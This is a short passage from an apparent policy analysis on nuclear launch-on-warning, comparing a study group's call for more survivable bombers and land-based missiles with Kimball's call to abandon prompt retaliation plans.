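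Launch on warning is the issue on which the study group and Kimball most nearly agree. The group wants bombers and land-based missiles that are harder to destroy, partly so that a president would feel less pressure to fire before an attack landed. Kimball wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Washington could make its forces harder to destroy without waiting for Moscow or Beijing to respond, and could then tell both that it had more time to check an alarm.
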